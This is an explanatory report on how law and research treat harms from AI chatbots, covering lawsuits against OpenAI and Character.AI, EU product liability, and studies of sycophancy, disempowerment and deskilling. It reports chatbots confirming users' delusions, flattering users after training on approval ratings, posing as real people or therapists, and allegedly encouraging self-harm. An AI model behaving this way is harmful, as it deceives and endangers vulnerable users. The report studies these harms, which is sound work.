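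Some early rulings were narrower than their headlines suggest. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge refused to let a similar case in state court delay the federal one. The judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

### Wrongful death

A wrongful death claim lets relatives recover damages for a death that someone else wrongfully caused. Nobody disputes that the death is a harm, so the parties argue about cause and responsibility.

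One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The alleged process is persuasion, but his father could not have brought the claim if the conversations had left Mathias with the same bleak beliefs and he had lived.

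Under Florida law, a defendant normally has a duty to prevent someone's suicide only if it has custody of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell, but Conway found that the defendants had a duty because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. This reasoning could apply to harms other than death if a company could foresee them.

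### Emotional injury in tort

A person who survives can sue for negligence, which means carelessness that breaches a legal duty and causes an injury. When the injury is purely emotional, American courts usually ask for something more, because they worry about invented claims and about liability without limit. What they ask for differs:

- Florida's "impact rule" generally requires a physical impact, or distress severe enough to cause a physical injury.
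- The "zone of danger" rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court applies to injured railway workers, requires that the defendant's carelessness struck the plaintiff or put him in immediate danger of physical harm.
- California requires neither if the defendant owed a duty directly to the plaintiff, but the distress must be serious.

Judges developed the first two rules for events like car crashes. A driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian puts her in danger at a definite moment, but a chatbot never touches its user, and any physical danger usually comes later, from what the user decides to do.

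California's supreme court dropped the requirement of physical injury for emotional distress claims in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A hospital had wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and asked her to tell her husband. She suspected him of an affair, and the marriage broke down. The court let the husband sue for his distress. He would have had no case if his wife's false belief had caused no distress.

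Relatives who sue over their own distress face a further obstacle. Garcia also sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress, the only claim Conway dismissed outright. Under Florida law, she wrote, sufficiently outrageous conduct typically involves offensive physical contact. The conduct must also target the plaintiff or happen in her presence, but everything here happened on Sewell's phone without his parents' knowledge. If courts take the expectation of physical contact literally, hardly anything a chatbot does to anyone could qualify.

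A court can sometimes step in before an injury happens. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman sued for negligence and product liability because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

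### Whether a chatbot is a defective product

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, and that the defect injured her. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The rule suits a machine with a rotating blade, because a court can examine the blade's guard without asking how careful the designer was.

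Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. One court refused to apply strict liability to the books for the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court treated Lyft's taxi app as a product when a plaintiff blamed it for distracting the driver who hit him, because his complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea in it.

Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, holding that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from its design, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The design claims included the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and its programming of chatbots with human mannerisms such as stuttering. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

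The line is clear for age checks but hard to draw for conversations. Training a model to sound affectionate is a design choice, but users encounter that choice only through the model's sentences. Lawyers also disagree about how much Conway decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after her ruling, while Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the ruling as a sign that the law is changing. Because the case settled, neither reading has been tested on appeal.

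If the San Francisco court accepts that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the plaintiffs will have to prove negligence instead of relying on product liability. Even under product liability, they would have to show an injury, since being misled by a defective chatbot is not enough to recover damages.

### State consumer law

States have more freedom. In 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, partly over its chatbots' human-like design. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits.

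Florida's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. The total would depend on what a court counts as a violation. If a million Floridians saw one misleading statement, a court could count one violation or a million, so the maximum penalty could be $10,000 or $10 billion.

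Garcia had sued under the same Florida law on deceptive practices. As a private plaintiff, she had to allege a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. Conway accepted her claim because many of the chatbots insisted they were real people, and Garcia alleged that Sewell believed it. Some chatbots also posed as licensed therapists, but Garcia had not specifically alleged that he believed this. The attorney general, by contrast, can ask for penalties and a court order without showing that any particular Floridian was deceived or lost anything. The consumer fraud laws of Arizona and Iowa state explicitly that a deceptive practice is illegal whether or not it misled or damaged anyone.

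The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also dispute that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and cite its flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them talking. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged minors from confiding in their families, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them.

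These laws do not require physical harm, but most of the states' examples are of suicide, violence or dangerous medical advice, which involve it or could lead to it. One likely reason is that a state has to show what "safe" means before it can prove that a claim of safety is false. A chatbot that only misinforms people is safe by the engineering definition, so the claim would be true, whereas one that gives dangerous medical advice is unsafe by any definition.

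The Florida Attorney General alleges in a complaint against OpenAI that users "have lost critical thinking skills". If the loss is lasting, it is epistemic degradation, and the state is treating it as a harm in its own right. The state could win its deception claim without proving this loss, by showing that OpenAI misled people about safety in other ways. It would need much better evidence to collect damages for the lost skills.

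Consumer law mostly covers false claims about a product, rather than false claims the product makes, so it probably wouldn't cover Karl's lie to Hannah about the wealth tax. But if Karl's developer had advertised him as a reliable source of information, a state could challenge the advertisement and use the invented neighbours as evidence.

### The federal tests for unfairness and deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies two tests to business practices, and harm plays a very different role in each. Many states borrow from these tests, and under Florida's statute, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations.

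A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

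If a companion app answers every goodbye with a reproach, the user's guilt would probably not count as substantial injury. If the messages led 100,000 people to pay $10 for another month, the $1 million total would count, because the FTC can add up small losses. The company could reply that users can simply close the app, and the FTC would then have to argue that the manipulation made closing it harder.

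Suppose the same company advertises that a licensed therapist answers every message, when a language model does. That claim would very likely be deceptive even if every user felt better afterwards, because people care whether their therapist is real. The FTC infers likely injury from a material false claim, because some consumers would probably have chosen differently without it. The materiality requirement thus largely takes the place of the proof of injury required by the unfairness test, and it resembles the test in EU consumer law.

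### A delusion without a death

Mariah Hill, who survived the psychological injury she alleges, sued OpenAI in October 2026. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with a loved one who had died, and that months of manipulation left her with "AI-induced psychosis". They say she is recovering but may never heal completely. The table shows what California's general rules would require of someone in her position.

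| Claim | Harm she must prove | Where that leaves her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful death | A death | No claim |
| Negligence | Serious emotional distress or illness | Possible without physical impact, if OpenAI owed her a duty |
| Product liability | An injury from a defect or missing warning | Possible, if ChatGPT is a product and the court accepts psychosis as an injury |
| Unfair competition | Lost money or property | Possible if a misleading claim led her to pay for ChatGPT, but she could recover only what she paid |

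Most of her case therefore depends on the psychosis. Suppose the chatbot had instead persuaded her that her loved one was speaking through it, and she had found this comforting and stayed well. She would have been just as wrong about what she was talking to, but she would have had no distress or illness to sue over and could at most have sought a refund of her subscription fee.

Hill would also have to prove that ChatGPT caused the psychosis, which is hard because grief alone can make people ill. Causation is even harder to prove for a plaintiff who was already ill, such as the man with bipolar disorder in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. American law does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable, but the defendant generally pays only for making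 the condition worse. Chat logs help because they show what the chatbot wrote and how the user's messages changed from week to week, a more complete record than most victims of human manipulators have.

### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislation has settled two of the questions being argued in American courts. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, defines software as a product, even when people use it over the internet without installing it, and defines personal injury to include "medically recognised damage to psychological health". It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that mentions neither software nor psychological health.

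A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely, though the company may rebut the presumption. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence.

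The directive does not entirely remove the problem of words and ideas. Its preamble states that information is not a product, and excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatism and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin, but the court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer might argue that the advice was only information. The better answer is probably that the product is the software that produced the advice, but no court has had a chance to decide this under the new directive.

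The directive covers personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If Karl's lies about a fund cost Hannah €40,000, she could not recover the money under the directive. If the shock made her clinically depressed, she could claim for the depression, including therapy and lost wages.

### What a diagnosis proves

The preamble explains that psychological damage must affect the victim's general state of health and be the kind that could require treatment. It refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. That list does not include "AI-induced psychosis", but it includes several psychotic disorders, so a doctor who examined Hill could probably diagnose one of those.

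This threshold is well above the York group's, which counts passing anger, and above the one for data protection claims, where slight but proven upset is enough. The higher threshold makes the injury much easier to verify. A doctor can examine the claimant against criteria that other doctors share, and medical records show when the symptoms began, so the claim does not depend on her own account of her feelings. A company can also predict roughly what it may have to pay for, which is difficult if annoyance counts.

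A diagnosis doesn't establish what caused the illness. Sewell's therapist diagnosed him but, if his mother is right, blamed the wrong technology. The directive's presumption of causation may help claimants in such cases, but they would still have to show that the chatbot was a likely cause.

The test also excludes people who were distressed without becoming ill, as the York group feared. Unless a doctor diagnoses a disorder, it excludes the man whose assistant makes all his decisions and the reader who can no longer judge an article for herself.

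A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly against clear evidence, and medicine recognises it as a symptom that can be part of a psychosis. But the woman on Reddit who believed an invented physics teacher was not deluded, and a psychiatrist would find nothing wrong with her.

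## Studies of distorted judgement and lost skill among AI users

Some harms build up over many conversations, none of which would lead anyone to seek medical or legal help. A woman might gradually adopt a chatbot's view of her marriage, or a doctor might get worse at a task that software now helps him with. In the largest study of distorted judgement, about 1 in 1,300 conversations with the chatbot Claude had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Users tended to rate risky conversations more highly than others. There is less evidence on lost skill, and the studies conflict.

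### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

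Their example is a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince him that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort his beliefs. It could pressure him into putting economic needs above nature even though he cares more about nature, which would distort his value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates his position, which would distort his action if he submitted it.

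This definition covers false beliefs even when they cause no distress, illness or financial loss. Hannah would count as disempowered, for example, because a chatbot turned her against a wealth tax with a story about invented neighbours.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

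| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected (1 in 60) | Claude validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion (1 in 70) | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude (1 in 2,100) |
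| Actions | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

In some of the severe cases, users believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Claude rarely invented the false belief itself and much more often agreed with something the user already suspected. In other conversations, it wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying.

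The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The ratings for the three kinds of distortion are not quite comparable, because those for beliefs depend on what Claude did, while those for value judgements and actions depend mostly on how much the user delegated. A high rating for actions therefore means that the user relied heavily on Claude, which may or may not have been bad for them.

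The ratings are also rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that confused "moderate" with "severe" would meet it, although severe cases were much rarer. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### What happened after the conversation

Some users later told Claude what they had done. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%), a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements.

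Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow users over time.

But a transcript can also make a conversation look worse than it was. Suppose a woman describes her husband's behaviour and Claude calls it abusive. Sharma and colleagues treat confident verdicts of this kind as a warning sign. The transcript would be the same whether he is abusive and she has learned something true that may protect her, or she left out half the story and Claude may have helped to end a good marriage.

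The study also has no baseline. A friend might have called the husband abusive too, and a man who was sure his neighbours were spying on him might have stayed sure without Claude. To find out what difference Claude made, researchers would have to interview users over time, or randomly give some of them a version that questions such beliefs. Sharma and colleagues recommend both.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about them, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

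### Training a chatbot on approval

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's script or moral verdict and regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

OpenAI had already trained an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on such ratings. The update, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

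In this kind of training, the model writes answers, and developers score them on several measures and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together reduced the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the update's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it can't measure them precisely.

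Sharma and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's training had the same weakness. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This is probably better than the result raw user ratings would produce, but the preference model did not correct the problem.

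### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can show how flattery affects people, which transcripts cannot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions and plans 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

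Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot that likewise either approved or disapproved. Afterwards, participants rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

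| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering AI compared with disapproving AI | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

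When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but did not detectably change how much the flattery influenced them. A law that only requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI would therefore probably not prevent this effect.

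These effects are large for one short exchange, but they come from comparing an AI that approved with one that disapproved. Some of the difference may be due to criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead used a neutral AI as the baseline. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This suggests criticism accounts for part of Cheng and colleagues' result. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval, so a neutral AI may have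 some of the same effect as a flattering one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which most of them discussed personal problems with an AI every other day. By the end, those who had the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but they were nearly as inclined to take their problems to the AI as to friends and family.

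A loss of 0.19 points is too small to count as an injury under any of the laws discussed so far, and most people would not notice it in themselves. The person who loses most from a flattering chatbot may also be someone who never used it, such as a user's sister who is still waiting for an apology.

### Complaints from people who like the answers

Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the flattering AI again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one over the neutral and challenging ones. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

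This is a serious problem for any law that relies on complaints. The EU's ban on harmful manipulation lets people file complaints with national authorities, and private lawsuits depend on somebody deciding to sue. Users who regret a message they sent might complain, but a man whom a chatbot has convinced that his brother is plotting against him is more likely to recommend the chatbot than to complain about it. A regulator who counted complaints would therefore learn about the regretted messages but miss many of the false beliefs.

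People are entitled to prefer a sympathetic listener, and participants who chose the flattering chatbot often said that it understood them best. But many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting an independent opinion when they were mostly getting their own back. A preference based on that mistake is weak evidence that the product is good for them, so a regulator who steps in is not necessarily just imposing her own taste.

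Regulators can look for sycophancy without waiting for complaints. Cheng and colleagues call it "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and propose audits before release. An auditor could give a chatbot the 2,000 forum posts and count how often it sided with the person everyone else thought was wrong. Such an audit would not show that any user was harmed, but it would be easy to repeat, and a company could not pass it by pointing to satisfied customers. The auditor would still need a standard for good advice. Cheng and colleagues used the judgement of an online forum, which they note reflects the norms of a particular group of people.

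### Endoscopists working without AI

Skill is easier to test than judgement, because an examiner can see how well someone performs without the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors look for abnormalities such as adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

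The researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

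A safety engineer would take this loss of skill seriously even under the narrow definition of harm, because a missed adenoma can lead to cancer. But a patient whose doctor missed one could not know that the same doctor might have found it a few months earlier, before losing some skill.

The study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or patients to be examined without it, so it can't prove that AI caused the decline. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the fall could reflect seasonal variation, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors began using AI for higher-risk patients, fewer of the remaining patients would have had adenomas to find. The review identified no other direct evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, as quoted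 by HMP Global Learning Network.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's rate from before AI to after its removal.

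The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could be temporary, disappearing once the AI is gone. They mention earlier research in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. Perhaps doctors who get used to waiting for a box on the screen search less actively on days without one, and start searching actively again when the boxes stop for good.

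The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed, and all the inexperienced doctors were gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

If the effect is temporary, it does not count as epistemic degradation, which means a lasting loss. Even a temporary effect would matter in practice, though, because hospitals that buy such software rarely plan to remove it, and doctors will need the unaided skill when the software fails.

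### AI tutors and students' learning

AI can also keep a student from acquiring a skill, but two randomized trials from 2026 suggest that it does not have to.

*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for material from the GRE, a graduate school entrance test. The AI tutors planned the lessons, taught by text and set practice problems. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

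*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a three-semester trial with 7,200 students, in which AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes improved learning. The researchers criticize many earlier studies for lasting only hours or weeks, or for testing students while they still had AI help. A test with AI help cannot reveal a lost skill, just as watching the Polish doctors work with the software on could not have revealed their decline.

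Both trials used AI that was set up to teach, so the results do not show how much a student would learn by using a chatbot to avoid working on a problem.

Students in the trial across 19 universities learned more, but their course evaluations did not change. If students don't notice that a tool is helping them, they may not notice one that is holding them back. A university that relied on satisfaction surveys could miss that harm, making the same mistake as OpenAI.

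Randomized trials like these have a baseline, which the Claude transcripts lack, and an outcome that schools already know how to measure. If students with an AI tutor did worse than those without one, that would be better evidence of harm than anything in the transcripts. But it would show only that they had learned less of one subject, not that they had become worse at forming true beliefs or judging evidence in general.

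### A hypothetical 100,000 cases a day

A hypothetical example shows how small harms add up. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1 in 1,000 leaves the user with a distorted belief or leads to an action she would not endorse. That is 100,000 cases a day, or 36.5 million a year. (Sharma and colleagues similarly estimate that 76,000 conversations a day have a severe potential to distort beliefs.) Suppose also that in a typical case, a quarrel lasts a week longer because the chatbot told someone she had nothing to apologize for.

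Hardly any of the laws discussed so far would cover that quarrel. It is too minor for the EU's ban on manipulation, involves no misuse of personal data, and causes neither the financial loss nor the harm to health that American law usually requires. Fixed damages of $100 per case would cost the company $10 million a day, mostly for quarrels that had ended long ago.

The severity of the overall harm depends on whether the same people are affected repeatedly. If the 100,000 daily cases involve different people each day, 36.5 million people each have one slightly worse week a year. If the same 100,000 people are affected every day, some would probably lose friends, jobs or marriages, and many of the 100,000 might well meet the EU's threshold, because the European Commission tells regulators to consider whether effects build up over time. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities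 because they did not link conversations to one another. Anthropic could link them with its users' consent, and it has itself suggested studying disempowerment in individual users.

Detection errors also matter more when cases are rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, as many as there are real cases, so half of its flags would be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for checking whether a new model is worse than the last, since the false alarms would affect both counts, but not for deciding whom to compensate.

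A regulator could therefore limit the rate of severe cases instead of looking for individual victims, as environmental agencies limit a factory's emissions without identifying whose asthma they made worse. An independent auditor would rate a random sample of conversations, and the company would have to keep severe cases below, say, 1 in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies' chatbots could be compared with Claude. The limit would apply to the chatbot's behaviour, such as confirming delusions. It would make less sense for delegation, because a company should not be fined whenever a user asks for a lot of help.

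### Delegation and loss of autonomy

Anthropic stresses that the users in its study were "voluntarily ceding" their agency rather than being passively manipulated. They asked questions like "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic's conclusion is convenient for the company that sells the chatbot, but it fits the conversations the study describes. The users' willingness also makes these cases different from the experiments in which Google DeepMind instructed a model to push people towards one side.

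People often hand over decisions without losing their autonomy, as when someone lets an accountant prepare her tax return. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself. They say that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Their example of a harmless loss is a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

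Sharma and colleagues explicitly measure the outcomes of delegation, not people's capacities. If a man's AI assistant chooses his insurance, doctor and appointments, and he would have endorsed every choice, they do not count him as disempowered. But he may have lost autonomy, because after a few years he may no longer know how to compare two insurance policies. Their study would miss this loss until it led to a choice he disliked.

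The researchers rely mainly on regret to tell when an action did not fit someone's values, but regret is an unreliable sign. Suppose a man sends a woman a message that Claude wrote, and she turns him down. He complains that the message did not sound like him. If she had agreed to dinner, he would probably have thanked Claude, even though the message would have been no more his own.

A better test is whether the person could go back to doing the task unaided. Pedersen and colleagues in effect ran this test on the Norwegian doctors, who did about as well after losing the software as they had before getting it. Some Claude users would probably fail it, since they said they could not get through the day without the chatbot. Anthropic found severe reliance of this kind in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. A company could test its assistant's effect by asking willing users to choose an insurance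 policy unaided and comparing them with similar people who had never had an assistant. Randomly assigning who gets the assistant at the start would make the comparison more convincing.

Even when people can reverse a decision to delegate, it is a free choice only if they made it themselves. A hospital usually decides whether its doctors work with AI, and the patient with the missed adenoma did not delegate anything. Similarly, a university decides whether to build a tutor into a course.

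A company that tries to protect its users' autonomy can also override their choices. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her son may want a straight answer, and a chatbot that keeps asking what she thinks does not help her. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their grading software sometimes passed one answer and failed another with the same advice, only because the first added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase is easy for a company to add and probably changes very little. The chatbot could instead give its opinion and the strongest case for the son's side, so that she has something to judge for herself.

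## Incident registers and laws that count deaths and dollars

Several organisations keep registers of incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and most include false information and damage to democracy as well as injuries. A few laws require companies to report incidents, but they mainly cover deaths, injuries and large property losses.

Suppose that during the 2029 European Parliament elections, an American company's chatbot tells 8,000 Dutch voters to vote on Sunday, as most of the EU does, when the Dutch vote on Thursday. About 3,000 of them go to their polling stations three days late and find them closed. The definitions that researchers use for monitoring cover this event, but California's law on advanced AI does not, and the EU's reporting duties probably don't either.

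### The OECD's definition of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wants countries to use the same terms for AI failures. Its report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. It found that definitions of actual harm generally focus on physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment, much as Guide 51 does.

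The OECD's own definition is wider. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

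Perset and Aranda explain that psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. Damage to an election counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and in other countries as harm to communities.

They include false information under violations of rights, so a false belief is apparently not a harm in itself. Telling people the wrong polling day qualifies because they lost their vote as a result. It is less clear that Hannah lost any right when a chatbot's lies turned her against a wealth tax. They also don't list loss of autonomy as a harm.

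The OECD also uses the word "hazard" differently from safety engineers, who would call a blade a hazard. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. If the company had corrected the polling day on Wednesday and everyone had voted, the chatbot's mistake would have been a hazard and not an incident.

These definitions can be broad partly because they don't require anyone to report anything. Perset and Aranda let each country decide which incidents are serious, and they note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

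Researchers who apply the definitions have to decide what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled three registers, including the OECD's own, and identified 1,901 incidents. It counts a harmful event or continuous episode once, together with any lawsuits and fines that follow. By this rule, 8,000 wrong answers about polling day are one incident, and a wrong answer to a single voter would be one too, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. The paper uses a language model to decide which records describe the same incident. The model keeps records separate when a match is uncertain, because merging them wrongly would erase an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

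### Tangible and intangible harm

The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is "observable, verifiable, and definitive", like an injury or a financial loss. Intangible harm is harm that nobody can directly observe or that has no material or physical effect, such as a violation of privacy or damage to democratic norms.

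CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because tangible harm is easier to detect, which makes data about it more consistent. An analyst who wants to know whether self-driving cars are getting safer can count crashes without first defining an invasion of a passenger's privacy. She can still record intangible harms separately, add her own categories, and distinguish harm that occurred from harm that might occur.

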